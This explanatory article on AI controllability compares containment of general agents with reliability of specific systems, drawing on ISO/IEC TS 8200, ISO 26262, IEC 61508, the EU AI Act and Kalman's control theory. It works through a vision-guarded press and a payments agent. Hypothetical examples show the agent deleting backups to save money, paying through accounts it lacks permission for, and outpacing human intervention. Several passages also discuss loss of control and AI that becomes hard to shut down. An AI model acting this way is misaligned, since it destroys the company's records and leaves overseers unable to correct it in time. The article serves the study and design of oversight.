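# Controllability of AI systems: containing a general agent and making a specific system reliable and predictable

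## Two questions asked about the control of an AI system

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define the controllability of an AI system as the property that lets a human or other external agent intervene in its functioning. Many people who write about controlling AI mean other things by it. Some worry about a general agent, an AI system that plans and acts on its own across many kinds of task and setting. They want to contain it by limiting what it can affect, whatever it tries to do. Others build a specific system, with a defined role and stated inputs, outputs and conditions of use, and they want it to fail rarely and behave as intended. A method that serves one of these aims may do nothing for the other.

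The British processor designer Arm defines controllability in the safety chapter of its white paper *Building Trustworthy AI*, titled *Second of the Six Key Challenges*, as preventing system failures (reliability) and getting the intended outcomes (predictability). Arm explicitly excludes the "ability to control and contain a generic AI system" from this definition. It adds that the risk grows when a system can repair, improve or replicate itself.

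The choice suits the white paper's purpose. Its opening chapter, Arm's *For AI to Grow, It Requires an Ethical Approach*, proposes a "chain of assurance" in which every company in an AI supply chain states which ethical risks it found in its own part and how it addressed them. A maker of camera modules can sign a statement about how its module fails, but it is hard to see what it could sign about a general agent that nobody has specified.

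Arm calls controllability a "risk", though it presumably means the lack of it. It also puts "the general topic of reliability engineering" out of scope just before defining controllability partly as reliability. Arm most likely means to leave ordinary product engineering to the people who already do it and to deal with failures that come from the AI: bad data, a change of environment between development and deployment, or a model based on faulty assumptions.

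The web edition has no exact date, but 2022 is the best guess for the current text. Its copyright line reads 2021–2022, and its opening chapter draws on a 2022 report from the security scheme PSA Certified, though Arm consulted several of its online sources in April 2021.

Endnote 13, attached to the claim about self-repair, self-improvement and self-replication, cites a paper on the question that Arm set aside. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that nobody can totally contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted humans. Their proof uses Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, which showed that no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever finish. If a step that hurts people is added to the end of a harmless program, the combined program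 does harm exactly when the original part finishes. A procedure that could always detect harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre, replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the argument does not preclude practical work on the safety of future systems. Alfonseca and colleagues also leave some room for such work, since they allow for approximate checks with a small but positive error rate.

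Their paper does not discuss self-repair, self-improvement or self-replication. Its closest remark is that machine learning lets computers adapt, which makes their eventual behaviour harder to foresee. Arm's first endnote excludes superintelligence from the white paper's scope as too speculative. The claim about the three abilities may well be right, but Arm's citation does not support it.

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), an international statement of research priorities in AI safety, makes a similar distinction but uses the word "control" differently from Arm. It has one chapter on developing trustworthy, secure and reliable systems and a separate chapter on control, meaning monitoring and intervention. Most of what Arm calls controllability would fall outside the chapter on control. Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, has also raised the question of containment. ITPro's *Arm CEO worried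 humans will inevitably lose control of AI* covers a Bloomberg interview in which he asked for an override, or some other way to shut a system down. He feared what researchers call loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it.

### A press and an agent

One example of a specific system is a vision model, a program that classifies images, used on a factory press that stamps metal parts. A camera points at the space under the ram, and the model classifies each frame as stop or run. When a hand enters that space, the output should be stop. The system's makers can write down its operating envelope, the conditions under which their claims about it should hold: this press, this camera angle, lighting between two stated levels, and workers with bare hands or in the yellow gloves that the factory issues.

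Suppose a company gives an AI agent an account on its servers, a mailbox and a budget of £20,000 a month, tells it to keep the suppliers paid and bring down the hosting bill, and leaves it to work out the steps. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (2026) describes such agents already entering network management, where one system interprets what its operators want, plans, calls outside tools and keeps records over long periods.

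For the press, reliability is measured by two rates: how often the press keeps moving when a hand goes in, and how often it stops when no hand is there. The predictability question is whether the factory can know beforehand which conditions will make the model fail, for example, whether glare off a fresh sheet of steel or gloves brought from home will do so. The containment question is easy to answer. The model's only output is one wire, so it cannot order steel, email anyone or start the press in the next bay. This containment does not protect the worker, because that one output can still cause the press to crush a hand.

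The agent is harder to contain. It can affect anything its account can reach on the servers, spend up to £20,000, and influence what people do after reading its emails. Nobody can list those responses in advance. The company can limit the agent without predicting its next action by capping its budget, narrowing its permissions or revoking its login, but none of these measures can recall an email that has already been sent.

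Reliability is hard even to define for the agent. The instruction "Bring down the hosting bill" doesn't specify whether deleting last year's backups counts as success. Until someone decides that, the agent has no specification to violate, so the company can't measure its failure rate. The company can measure narrow tasks, such as how many invoices in a thousand the agent pays twice, but a good result on invoices is little evidence of how the agent will handle backups.

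### Faults, failures and harm

Most of the terms engineers used for things going wrong before AI also apply to AI systems. *Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems* (2026) summarises the taxonomy of Avizienis and colleagues, in which a fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong state inside the system, and a failure is a departure from the specification. If the training images for the press show only clean yellow gloves, that gap is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years. When a worker reaches in with an oily glove and the model classifies it as sheet metal, the misclassification is an error. The system fails when it does not send the stop signal.

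Not everyone uses the terms in this order. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765:2017, in which an error can also be a human action that gives an incorrect result, and a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software. In that usage the error comes first, and is made by whoever assembled the training images. The paper warns that the terms' meanings vary across standards and fields. The Avizienis order is probably more convenient for AI systems, because a defect in a trained model often doesn't come from a single human mistake.

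A failure is not yet an injury. Harm, in safety engineering, is injury to people or damage to things they value. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and the moving ram is a hazard even on days when the vision model works perfectly. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, has notation for this that keeps the pieces apart. *F* is a failure of a stated kind in one exposure, here one hand going under the ram. *H* is harm given that failure, after the other protective measures have had their chance, and *S* is the severity of the harm. The average loss per exposure is then

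$$P(F)\times P(H\mid F)\times E[S]$$

where *P* stands for a probability and *E* for an average, taken here over the cases in which harm occurs. Some invented figures show how it works. Say the model misses one hand in 10,000, one miss in 50 leads to an injury, and an injury costs £500,000 on average. The loss comes to £1 for each time a hand goes in. With 10,000 such entries a year, the factory should expect one injury in about fifty years. Now the factory fits a light curtain, a row of beams that cuts the power when anything breaks them. *P(H|F)* falls, perhaps a long way, and the worker is safer. The vision model is exactly as unreliable as it was before.

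*R-BED* counts misuse separately from this product, and it also has a separate entry for harm from intended behaviour that meets every claim about the system. For example, if the company's specification mentions only cost and the agent deletes the backups to save money, the company has lost its records even though nothing has failed in the engineer's sense. The framework defines the system to include the model's prompts, tools, permissions and operating context as well as the model itself. Under this definition, an agent with a £200 budget and the same agent with a £20,000 budget are different systems, and a test of the first gives little evidence about the second.

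There is usually a chance to act between a fault and an injury. A simple model from dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably rely on a system, describes this with four states: OK, error, safe failure and unsafe failure. In the OK state, the system works as it should. In the error state, something inside is wrong but the system has not yet failed. For example, the press's vision model has misclassified one frame but will process several more before the ram comes down. The system may then recover or fail. The failure is safe if the press halts for no reason and the shift loses ten minutes, but unsafe if the press keeps running with a hand under the ram, even if the worker pulls the hand out in time.

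Engineers have three broad strategies for steering a system through these states. In fault avoidance, they try to keep it in the OK state by removing causes before they act, for example by adding oily gloves to the training images. In fault tolerance, they expect some faults to get through and try to return the system from the resulting error to normal operation, or at least make it fail safely. The factory might mount a second camera with its own model and stop the press whenever either model reports a hand. This should make unsafe failures rarer, provided the two models do not miss the same hands. It also makes false stops more common, and a floor manager with a quota to meet may try to turn the system off.

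Resilience is the loosest of the strategies, and it matters most for disturbances that the designers did not list. *Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems* describes it as resistance followed by recovery, and cites work by Hollnagel, Woods and Leveson, who ask whether a system can respond, monitor, anticipate and learn. If a forklift knocks the camera a few degrees out of line, a resilient plant notices, runs the press on two-handed buttons until someone has realigned the camera, and then adds an alignment check to the start of every shift. Much of that resilience comes from the staff and very little from the vision model.

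Stopping is an obvious safe state for the press, but the agent may not have one. Halting it halfway through moving a customer database between servers may leave the company worse off than letting it continue. Errors can also last longer in an agent because it keeps records between tasks. A wrong entry for a supplier's bank details can remain for weeks before a payment goes out.

Once the payment goes out, the outcome depends on the people around the agent. *R-BED* splits their response into the probability that they detect a failure, the probability that they then intervene in time, and the probability that a timely intervention contains the damage. (Containment here means limiting the damage from a single failure, not limiting everything the agent can affect.) If the accounts staff notice 90% of wrong payments, reach the bank in time for half of those, and recover the money in 80% of the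 cases they reach in time, they recover the money from 36% of wrong payments. An agent that works faster than the staff can read lowers the probability that they intervene in time, even if it makes no more mistakes than before.

A company would also want to know things about its agent that faults and failures don't cover. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* adds questions about authority and accountability, which don't arise for the press. Can anyone trace an action back to the instruction behind it? Did the agent still have permission when it acted? When did a plan become a commitment that somebody must answer for? Which records will survive for recovery and audit?

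### Control and alignment

Control is also different from alignment, which means giving a system the intended goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the methods for managing a superintelligence into two classes, which Alfonseca and colleagues set out in a table. Capability control limits what the system can do, for instance by boxing it in, running it on inferior hardware, or setting tripwires that shut it down when it becomes too dangerous. Motivation selection shapes what the system pursues, for instance by programming ethical principles into it. Containment belongs with capability control and alignment with motivation selection, although Bostrom's phrase "the control problem" covers both classes. The classes overlap somewhat, since he also counts incentives as capability control, and a reward only restrains an agent that wants it. Still, a system can have either alignment or control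 without the other. The company's agent might want exactly what the company wants and pay the wrong supplier anyway because it misread an invoice. An agent with bad goals can do much less damage with a read-only login than with access to the budget, though it might still leak information by email.

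## Controllability as the ability to intervene

A read-only login limits an agent even when nobody is watching it, but intervention requires a person or machine that can see what the system is doing and make it do something else. The main official text on this ability is ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification also known as TS 8200. Its definition of controllability comes from ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary of AI terms (ISO/IEC, 2022).

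The ISO/IEC vocabulary calls a system autonomous only if it can change its own goal or its intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that works under such outside constraint is heteronomous. The company's agent chooses its own steps, but it is heteronomous, even if its vendor calls it autonomous, because the company set its goals and can revoke its login.

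The original proposal for TS 8200, which the British standards body BSI published, described external control as a way to make systems "behave as intended and within functional safety limits". That is close to Arm's sense of controllability, but the phrase is missing from the matching passage of the final text. The joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, which wrote the specification, still gives good behaviour as a reason for wanting controllability, since an outside agent can then make sure that the system does what people expect. But a system that behaves badly is still controllable as long as somebody can step in.

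### The parts of an intervention

The committee uses "control" in the engineering sense, which means monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output and correcting it when the two differ. Risk managers use the word to mean an organisation's ability to influence or restrict risky activities. A company that trains its staff well has controls in this second sense but may still have no way to stop its agent.

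The controller is the authorised human or other external agent that controls the system. It acts through control points, the parts of the system's interface where someone can apply a control. A control point can be a software function, a physical switch or a subsystem that receives signals. On the press, the control points might be an emergency stop button, a dial for the stroke rate, a key switch that takes the vision model out of the circuit, and the main breaker. The span of control is the subset of these points that serves a particular purpose. For example, someone who wants to clean the die safely needs the key switch and the breaker but not the dial.

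When the shift supervisor turns the key and puts the press on two-handed buttons, control passes from the vision model to the worker. ISO/IEC call this a transfer of control and treat it only as a handover, since the worker has not yet pressed anything. The old controller disengages by releasing its control points, and the new one engages by taking them over, perhaps with a confirmation such as a lamp. Either side can be uncertain during the handover. If the model has disengaged but the worker thinks it is still guarding the ram, neither controls the press for a few seconds.

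Intervening also has a cost of control, which covers the resources spent (time, space, energy, material) and any effects on the surroundings. An emergency stop might lose the factory ten minutes of production and leave a half-stamped sheet jammed in the die. The specification treats the cost of a handover separately, which seems right, because the handover can take the most effort. A worker needs only a second to put both hands on the buttons, but an accountant who takes over from the company's agent may have to read thirty email threads to learn what the agent has promised.

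In this vocabulary, a state is a stage or phase of a system's operation. A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. The committee counts every other state as unsafe, including uncertain ones. It also separates safety from success. In its example, an AI system wrongly predicts that a loan applicant will not repay and blocks the loan. The system has failed to operate as specified, but this does not make its state unsafe. A system can also cause harm while operating as specified. If the press's specification mentions only hands and a worker leans in with a forearm, the press can run as specified and break the arm.

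A system is in an "out of control state", which is one kind of unsafe state, when it cannot listen for feasible control instructions or cannot execute them. The causes ISO/IEC lists are fairly ordinary: interrupted communication, defects, limited resources and security. If a company's network goes down for two minutes and nobody can reach the agent, the agent is out of control in this sense, but it will listen again when the network returns. AI safety researchers, by contrast, use "loss of control" to mean that there is no clear way to regain control. ISO/IEC uses that phrase in defining a safe state but does not define the phrase itself.

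### Two conditions and two systems

The committee considers controllability achievable if an AI system meets two conditions:

- The system can represent its states to a controller well enough for the controller to control it.
- The system can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and these change its state.

A system can represent its states through internal parameters or through characteristics observable from outside. The controller may request a value, receive a signal, or watch what the machine does. The specification advises designers to choose states that are meaningful for the system's task and last long enough to be tested. Qualified people should be able to observe each state, and there should be defined operations for entering it.

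The committee concedes that designers cannot always list every state, because nobody can work out in advance everything that a deep learning model might output. This is a large concession, since a controller cannot easily respond to an unidentified state.

An instruction to change state can fail, in which case the system may return to its original state and try again. Even a successful change can have irreversible side effects on the surroundings. The committee therefore counts control as effective only if the system obeyed, the side effects are acceptable, the controller used the right span of control, and the control worked as intended.

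The definition of controllability requires the controller to be external, so an AI system cannot count as its own controller. The committee therefore treats a controllable AI system as a "system of systems". One part does the AI work and the other provides the controllability, and the second part counts as an external agent even if the same manufacturer ships both together. On the press, the vision model does the AI work, while the key switch, its wiring and the lamp provide the controllability.

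This is a slightly odd use of "external", but it is practical because engineers can test the controlling part separately and check that it still works when the AI part has gone wrong. If the company asks its agent to pause whenever the agent judges that it might be making a mistake, the pause depends on the same judgement that led to the mistake. A program that cuts off the login after fifty deletions doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. The program may have faults, but the company can find them without understanding the agent.

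*Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, or *Position* (2026), sets a stricter standard than ISO/IEC's two conditions. It requires that higher-priority signals can reliably constrain, interrupt, override or redirect a running system, and that the system works normally when no such signal is active. ISO/IEC's conditions do not specify how often an instruction has to work. A stop command that succeeds nine times in ten satisfies them on a generous reading but would presumably fail *Position*'s definition. The paper offers that definition as a design target, and its experiments do not validate a full system of this kind.

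### Controllability in control theory

Control engineers have an older and much stricter meaning. Rudolf Kalman introduced it around 1960 for systems whose state is a list of *n* numbers, written *x*, that changes at each time step according to

$$x(t+1)=Ax(t)+Bu(t)$$

Here *u* is the input that the controller chooses. The matrix *A* describes how the system changes by itself, and *B* describes how the input acts on it. The system is controllable if, from any starting state, some sequence of inputs can take it to any other state in a finite number of steps. After *n* steps the state is

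$$x(n)=A^{n}x(0)+A^{n-1}Bu(0)+\dots+ABu(n-2)+Bu(n-1)$$

The controller has no influence over the first term. The rest is a combination of the columns of $B$, $AB$ and so on up to $A^{n-1}B$. The controller can therefore reach every state exactly when those columns point in *n* independent directions:

$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,B\;\;AB\;\;\cdots\;\;A^{n-1}B\,]=n$$

Extra steps do not help, because $A^n$ and all higher powers of *A* are combinations of the lower ones (this is the Cayley–Hamilton theorem).

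A cart on a rail makes a good example. Let the two numbers in its state be position and speed, with the position growing by the speed at every step:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose first that the input changes the speed, so that $B=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$. Then $AB=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$, and

$$[\,B\;\;AB\,]=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has rank 2, so the cart is controllable. To move it from rest at position 0 to rest at position 1, the controller applies an input of 1 and then −1.

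Now suppose that the input shifts the cart along the rail and leaves its speed alone, so that $B=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$. Then $AB$ equals $B$, and

$$[\,B\;\;AB\,]=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The rank is 1, so the cart is not controllable. If it starts with a speed of 3, the controller can hold it in place forever by dragging it back by 3 at every step. But the controller can never bring the speed to zero, so the cart moves off as soon as the dragging stops.

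Engineers test observability, which is whether the controller can see the state, separately from Kalman's controllability. A sensor that reports only the cart's position is enough, because the controller can calculate the speed from two consecutive readings if it remembers its own inputs, but one that reports only the speed never reveals the position. ISO/IEC's requirement that a system represent its states is roughly observability. Its requirement that the system execute instructions resembles Kalman's controllability but is weaker, because the instructions must change the state but need not be able to produce every state, so an emergency stop alone is enough.

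The rank test also places no limit on the size of the inputs or the path the system takes, so a cart can pass even if the only quick route to its target goes through a wall. Nobody can write down an *A* and a *B* for the company's agent, which isn't a linear system anyway, so the test can't certify it. But the test does show why a working control point isn't enough, because the cart that fails still responds to every input it receives.

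### Drivers and users

In ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, controllability is a rating that engineers give to a dangerous event. It measures the ability to avoid a specified harm through the driver's timely reactions, as Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, report. There are four classes, and the standard gives rough percentages for them:

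| Class | Meaning | Drivers who can avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Fewer than 90% |

Engineers combine the controllability class with the severity of the possible injuries (S1 to S3) and with exposure (E1 to E4), which measures how often the car is in a situation where the event would be dangerous. This gives an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, the car industry's counterpart to the integrity levels of the general standard IEC 61508. In the official table, the level depends on the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives level D, the most demanding, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower sums, and for anything in class C0, ordinary quality management is enough.

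For example, a fault might make the steering assistance jerk the wheel on a motorway. Ratings of S3, E4 and C3 add up to 10, so the steering system has to meet level D. If the engineers limit the motor's force so that 95% of drivers can hold their lane, the controllability rating drops from C3 to C2 and the required level from D to C. The steering may jerk as often as before, but the reliability requirement is less strict because more drivers can keep control. Under this standard, the ability to intervene can therefore replace some of the required reliability, but not all of it.

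Shinde and colleagues, several of whom work for the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, point out that the controllability classes also assume an attentive driver. The classes therefore cannot apply directly to vehicles at automation levels 4 and 5, which do not rely on a human to take over. Rating every event in such a vehicle C3 would be cautious, but it would discard all information about how well the vehicle can recover without a driver. The paper proposes widening controllability to include the vehicle's own fallback capability and how predictable its behaviour is to people outside it. This would make the rating useful again, but it would also remove the external controller that ISO/IEC's definition for AI systems requires.

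A third standard, ISO/IEC 25059, *Quality model for AI systems* (2023), lists the qualities that a buyer or tester might look for in an AI system. User controllability, which it places under usability, is the degree to which a user can appropriately intervene in the system's functioning in a timely manner. A related quality, intervenability, is the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or a hazard. Robustness, which is how well the system keeps giving correct results under any circumstances, comes under reliability, so a system can score well on robustness and badly on both forms of intervention.

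The TS 8200 committee explains that user controllability concerns the interface, while its own term concerns the functions that make control possible. A stop button behind a cabinet fails on user controllability, while one within the worker's reach but with no wires attached fails on controllability in the TS 8200 sense. The quality model usefully adds the words "degree" and "timely", which cover how much intervention a system allows and whether it can come in time.

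The draft second edition, CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), brings the texts closer together by adopting the terms "controller" and "control point" from TS 8200 and referring readers there for a description of controllability. The note beneath its definition of "control" is about social sustainability and evidently belongs to another entry.

Some designers doubt that a general ability to intervene is worth much to a user. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) starts from the fact that people adopt AI to have less to do. If control means directing the whole interaction, a controllable system gives them back the work they wanted to avoid. The paper therefore proposes a variant of controllability in which users can intervene but do not have to monitor the AI in detail or correct it repeatedly. This aim is sensible, but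 it makes interventions harder to time, because a user who isn't watching must first find out that something is wrong.

### Oversight and accuracy in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers intervention and reliability in separate articles, both for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to an AI coding agent, lists the five abilities that Article 14(4) requires of an overseer. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of the human tendency to over-rely on its output, and interpret that output correctly. The overseer must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system, and to interrupt it with a stop control or an equivalent.

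Understanding, alertness and interpretation depend largely on the person. Only overriding and stopping are interventions in the ISO/IEC sense. The handbook matches stopping to an escape key and a rewind command. These are fairly easy to build, but no such control will keep an overseer sceptical after the agent has been right four hundred times in a row.

Article 14 also requires a human overseer, whereas a controller under TS 8200 can be a machine. The light curtain that cuts power to the press is such a controller, but it doesn't provide human oversight. The committee calls controllability a "technical prerequisite" of human oversight. This seems right, because a person cannot oversee a system effectively if it has no control points, but having them does not by itself provide oversight. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence and Technical Standardisation* (2024) divides human oversight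 into understanding, monitoring and intervention, and finds that an earlier ISO report on the ethics of AI builds mainly on intervention. The paper argues that a definition for European purposes must fit the Act but should also take account of the international standards.

Article 15 covers performance, requiring high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. The instructions for use must declare the levels of accuracy. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the Act suggests backup and fail-safe plans for this. A further rule applies to systems that go on learning after sale. Manufacturers must satisfy both Article 14 and Article 15, so a good stop button does not excuse poor accuracy. The company's agent is probably subject to neither article, since paying suppliers and trimming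 a hosting bill are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The two articles give few numbers, and the Act leaves the detail to European standards. A company that follows a standard the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards, with human oversight, accuracy and robustness as separate items. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025.

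Two of the standards discussed here, the vocabulary ISO/IEC 22989 and the quality model ISO/IEC 25059, are also European standards. CEN adopted the first edition of the quality model, ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2024), without modification in August 2024. Voting on the draft second edition closed on 12 March 2026. CEN gives July 2027 as its publication date, and the 2023 text stands until then. That text provides terminology for specifying and measuring quality. It indicates that intervention should be timely but gives no limit in seconds, so manufacturers will have to find one elsewhere.

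### The press and the agent under the two conditions

The press as a machine easily meets ISO/IEC's conditions. It has few states: the ram is up, coming down or halted, or the power is off. Anyone nearby can see which state the press is in, and a single stop signal takes it out of the dangerous state, when the ram is coming down.

That signal normally comes from the vision model, which makes the model the controller of the press. The model is also an AI system, controlled by the supervisor with the key. It displays "stop" or "run" for each frame, and the supervisor can remove it from the circuit, so it meets both conditions too. But it can't warn the supervisor that it is about to mistake an oily glove for sheet metal. The supervisor has no reason to turn the key until the ram is already falling towards a hand, when there may be half a second left. Full controllability in the ISO/IEC sense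 doesn't protect the worker in that half second, but the light curtain does, because it reacts to the hand directly and doesn't depend on a warning from the model.

The agent's states are hard even to define. The company could define some, such as "processing invoices" or "waiting for a reply", and the agent could report them faithfully, but the list might omit the state that matters, such as "about to delete the only copy of last year's accounts". A log of the agent's commands helps, but it doesn't show which command will turn out to matter. The committee counts uncertain states as unsafe, so on a strict reading of TS 8200, the agent is in an unsafe state for much of the time it is running. That reading may be too strict to be useful, but it fairly reflects how often the company doesn't know what state the agent is in.

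The agent does better at accepting instructions. It has a stop command, and if that fails, the company can revoke its login. But the agent can act faster than an employee can intervene. If it deletes one backup every two seconds, and an employee needs thirty seconds to read an alert and ten more to revoke the login, it will delete twenty more backups before it loses access.

The company could make a person approve every action instead. At a thousand actions a day and thirty seconds each, approval would take more than eight hours a day, which is a full-time job. That person would probably start clicking "approve" without reading within the first week. Requiring approval only for deletions and large payments would take much less time, but it works only if the company has guessed correctly which kinds of action are dangerous.

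The agent may also obey a stop command at once, but only after the backups are gone. By the two conditions, the company was still in control throughout, because the agent executed the instruction and its state changed from running to stopped. This case fails the specification's further tests for effective control, because the side effects were unacceptable, but those tests apply only after the event and don't give the employee more time to intervene.

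*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems spread across infrastructure and institutions, arguing that they can become difficult to control well before they become impossible to shut down. People have to notice the activity, trace it to its source, have the authority to act, and isolate the right components while keeping essential functions running. They also need to know which consequences a shutdown can still prevent. The company faces each of these problems on a smaller scale. For example, if only the agent has paid suppliers for a year, the staff may hesitate to stop it because none of them remembers how to make the payments.

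The company can fix some of this without changing the agent. It can keep everything the agent deletes in a recycle bin for thirty days and delay every payment to a new account by twenty-four hours. The agent still makes the same mistakes at the same speed, but the employee who needs forty seconds now has a day or a month. A ten-minute delay on outgoing email protects less, because someone can catch a bad message only if they are reading the queue.

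## Reliability: failing rarely under stated conditions

A recycle bin and a payment delay limit the harm the agent's mistakes do to the company, while reliability concerns how often mistakes happen. Reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function for a stated period within its operating envelope. A bare number such as "99.9% reliable" gives little information about that probability. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence.

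### Failure, envelope and evidence

The definition of failure comes first because it is the easiest part to abuse. If the makers of the press's vision model count only undetected hands as failures, they can reach perfect reliability by never letting the press run. They also have to count false stops and state how many they will accept.

Pan and colleagues count an agent's unacceptable conduct as failure even when the result is right. An agent fails if it pays the correct supplier through an account it had no permission to use, but succeeds if it notices that it lacks the information to decide and passes the invoice to a person. They also count a correct answer that follows from unsound reasoning as a failure. This criterion is harder to apply because, as they acknowledge, the reasoning a model writes out may not be what produced its answer.

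The definition also has to state whether one success is enough. If an agent gets the monthly payment run right 90% of the time and the months are independent, it will get all twelve months right in 28% of years. Pan and colleagues therefore want testers to report how often an agent succeeds in every one of several repeated trials. A Princeton study of agents also separates this form of consistency from average accuracy.

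The stated conditions for the press already include the camera angle, the lighting and the gloves. For an agent, they have to cover its users, the inputs it will receive, its tools, and any hostile material it may encounter. A maker can lower the failure rate by narrowing the stated conditions, for example by excluding oily gloves, but workers will still wear them.

Evidence of reliability has to come from the exact configuration in use, so Pan and colleagues want the affected parts retested whenever someone changes the model, a prompt, a tool or a workflow. If the vendor of the company's agent updates the model every month, much of the evidence is valid for only a month.

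Evidence of reliability must also include exposure, which is how much the system was used while the failures occurred. Companies testing self-driving cars in California report disengagements, the occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Zoox had 0.593 disengagements per thousand miles and Waymo had 0.083, so Zoox's rate was about seven times higher. The raw counts give the opposite ranking, with 224 for Waymo and 58 for Zoox, because Waymo drove far more.

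Pan and colleagues also checked whether the rates were falling. Cruise's fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%. Waymo's seemed to fall by 2%, but its disengagements were more irregular than simple chance would produce, and after a correction for this the fall could have been due to chance. Disengagements are also not crashes, and the count omits dangerous moments in which nobody takes the wheel. The records for agents are even worse. Incident registries contain many accounts but no totals for hours worked or tools called, so nobody can calculate rates from them.

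### How rare is rare enough

The functional-safety standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions, which are the functions that bring a machine to a safe state or keep it there. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of permitted rates for dangerous failures:

| Level | Per demand, if needed at most once a year | Per hour, if needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
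| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

With the same invented figures for the press, 10,000 hands a year go under the ram and the model misses one in 10,000, or one hand a year. If the press runs for 4,000 hours a year, the model has $2.5\times10^{-4}$ dangerous failures per hour, 25 times the limit for the lowest level. A vision model that detects 99.99% of hands is therefore far from reliable enough to be the worker's only protection.

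The numerical targets in IEC 61508 apply most directly to hardware that wears out at random. For design mistakes, which include all software faults, the standard prescribes development methods that get stricter as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises. From SIL 2 upwards, it also advises against using AI for automatic fault correction. A trained model's errors are much more like design mistakes than wear, since the same image will normally produce the same wrong answer every time.

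Those methods assume that engineers write software to a specification, which nobody does for a neural network. The ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), tries to address this by grading uses of AI according to how closely they are involved in the safety function. A vision model that decides when to stop the press is at level A1. If a light curtain performs the safety function instead, the model may drop to level C, which covers AI that can affect the safety function only indirectly. In this case, each hand the model misses places another demand on the curtain. At level D, the AI is separated well enough to have no effect on the safety function. The remaining levels cover AI that supports a safety function without making its decisions (A2) and AI that engineers use while developing one (B1 and B2).

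TR 5469 also puts AI technologies into three classes. Class I technology can meet the existing safety standards. Class II technology cannot meet them fully, but engineers can identify other methods that make up the difference. Class III is technology for which engineers cannot identify such methods. A deep network watching for hands is presumably Class II at best. As a technical report, TR 5469 contains no requirements, and it does not specify what failure rate the factory may claim for such a network. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, so it can set requirements for manufacturers. It has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

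Aviation's target of about $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour is much stricter than that of most factories. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that regulators do not want even one catastrophic failure in the working life of all the aircraft of a given type, and a modern type makes between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each.

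Self-driving cars may need something similar. Human drivers in the United States have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, and Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept even a tenfold improvement as good enough. They cite Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, though the country already has about 3,200 road deaths a year. A target 100 or 1,000 times better than human drivers would reach or exceed the aviation range.

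### Counting the tests

Suppose the factory wants to show by testing alone that the vision model misses fewer than one hand in a thousand. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent tests without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. The factory wants this chance to be small, at most $1-C$, where *C* is the confidence it wants. Solving for *n* gives

$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

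For a rate of $10^{-3}$ and 95% confidence, the factory needs 2,995 tests without a single miss. For $10^{-6}$ it needs about 3 million. At 10,000 hands a year the first takes under four months of ordinary production and the second takes 300 years. (The 95% is not the probability that the model is good enough. It means that a model with a miss rate of *p* or worse would have failed the test at least 95% of the time.)

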